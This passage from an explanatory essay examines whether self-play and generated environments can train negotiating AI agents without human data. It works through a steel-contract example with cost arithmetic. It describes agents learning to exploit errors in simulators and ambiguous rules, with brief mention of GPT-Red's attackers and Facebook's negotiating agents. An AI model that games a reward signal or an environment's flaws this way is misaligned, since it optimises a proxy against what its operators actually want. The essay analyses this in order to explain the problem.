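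| Absolute Zero | The model, in three set forms | Python | Python | Python |
| R-Zero | The model | Question format and filters | The model's majority answer | None |
| SPICE | The model, from human documents | Question format | Answers in the documents | None |
| Language Self-Play | The model | Instruction templates | Reward model, plus a quality score | None |
| GameSmith | Models, within three templates | Models, within three templates | Fixed template code | Game program and a copy of the model |
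| Co-RL | Existing human problems | Answer format | Another model's majority answer | None |
| Multi-agent self-supervision | GPT-5.5 | Researchers' instructions | The model | A computer that runs the team's code |
| Self-play pretraining | The generator | Minimal programming language | The learner's progress | None |

The tasks column has changed most, with models now writing many of their own problems, but scoring still usually relies on a program, a document or a separately trained model. The simulator is a computer or another model, if there is one at all.

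In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argued that a closed system can keep improving if it has enough capacity, broad enough experience, and feedback that stays in line with what outside observers want. He proposed using many narrow language games, each with its own rules and scoring. This makes feedback easier to specify, but someone or something still has to choose games whose scores reflect what people care about.

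In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that self-play had appealed because it might create models from computing power without data, but that competition between agents develops only a limited set of skills, such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought self-play was now used in related forms, such as debate and models rewarded for finding mistakes. Negotiation is therefore a favourable test case for self-play, but even there self-play still needs outside information.

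### A contract negotiation, step by step

Competition can replace a grader only where the rules define winning. Suppose a company wants to buy 1,000 tonnes of steel. It can pay $700,000 with no penalty for late delivery, or $720,000 with one. A late delivery would cost the company $100,000 in lost production. If the supplier would be late 30% of the time without the penalty and 5% with it, the expected costs are as follows, ignoring any penalty payments:

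| Contract | Price | Expected cost of delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $700,000 | $30,000 | $730,000 |
| Penalty | $720,000 | $5,000 | $725,000 |

An agent scored on price learns to give up the penalty, although the company would be better off keeping it. A better score would include the cost of delays, but calculating that cost requires knowing the late rates. If the simulator assumed a 15% late rate without the penalty, the total would appear to be $715,000, and training would again favour the wrong contract. Playing against a copy of itself would make the agent better at getting that contract but would not reveal the error.

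The simulated supplier also has to react as a real one would. Suppose the buyer can threaten to walk away. If the supplier gives in, the buyer saves $20,000. If not, the buyer has to go elsewhere and pays an extra $30,000. When a copy of the model plays the supplier and gives in 80% of the time, the threat is worth

0.8 × $20,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = +$10,000.

If real suppliers give in only 40% of the time, it is worth

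0.4 × $20,000 − 0.6 × $30,000 = −$10,000.

Self-play would teach the buyer to make a threat that loses money, a failure like that of Facebook's early negotiating agents.

The equilibrium guarantee offers no protection against such errors, because the buyer and supplier can both gain from a deal.

Self-play could still help here. An opposing copy of the agent might notice that the contract does not specify where the supplier must deliver the steel and exploit the gap, so the company could correct the draft before signing. Competition is good for finding such moves, but their value depends on how suppliers and courts would respond.

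### Could models, experience or generated worlds fill the gap?

One reply is that language models can play the missing people. They have learned from a large record of how people argue, bargain and complain, so they are much better stand-ins than random or scripted opponents. In the car-sales experiment, the best training partner was a customer model that also learned. But a model also played the test customers, so the experiment didn't test whether the seller's skill carries over to human customers.

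Training can also exploit errors in a simulation that is realistic on average. A model might predict suppliers' replies to ordinary offers very well but be wrong about a strange one. If the error favours the agent, reinforcement learning will make that offer more common. Developers therefore need to check the simulated people again on the tactics the trained agent uses. Keeping the agent close to human conventions, as in the Diplomacy research, reduces this risk but also limits what the agent can discover.

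Learning from deployment avoids the problem of simulated people, because real suppliers respond and real deliveries arrive late or on time, but it requires a lot of experience. In the steel example, the penalty is worth paying for if the late rate without it is above 25%. If the true rate is 30%, a company would need the results of roughly 600 contracts to show reliably that it is above 25%. SPIRAL's main training run, by comparison, used 51,200 samples. Real mistakes also cost money, and suppliers may change their behaviour once they recognise how the agent behaves.

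A practical compromise would be for the agent to practise mostly in simulation and for the company to use real outcomes to correct the simulator. A few hundred deliveries could improve the assumed rate of late deliveries, even if they were far too few to train the agent directly. The company would still have to decide which outcomes to measure.

Machine-built environments are the most promising option where a program can determine the consequences of an action. Like GameSmith, *ReSyn* (2026) generates training tasks automatically, and it pairs each question with a program that checks the answers. This could greatly expand practice in mathematics, programming and formal games. The checks still need testing, since GPT-Red's attackers exploited ambiguous rules.

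Generated code helps much less with facts about people. Two models could independently write the same simulator of steel suppliers and agree on every outcome, even if both wrongly assumed that suppliers are late 15% of the time. GameSmith's check would accept the program because it tests whether the code matches the description, without checking the description against real suppliers.
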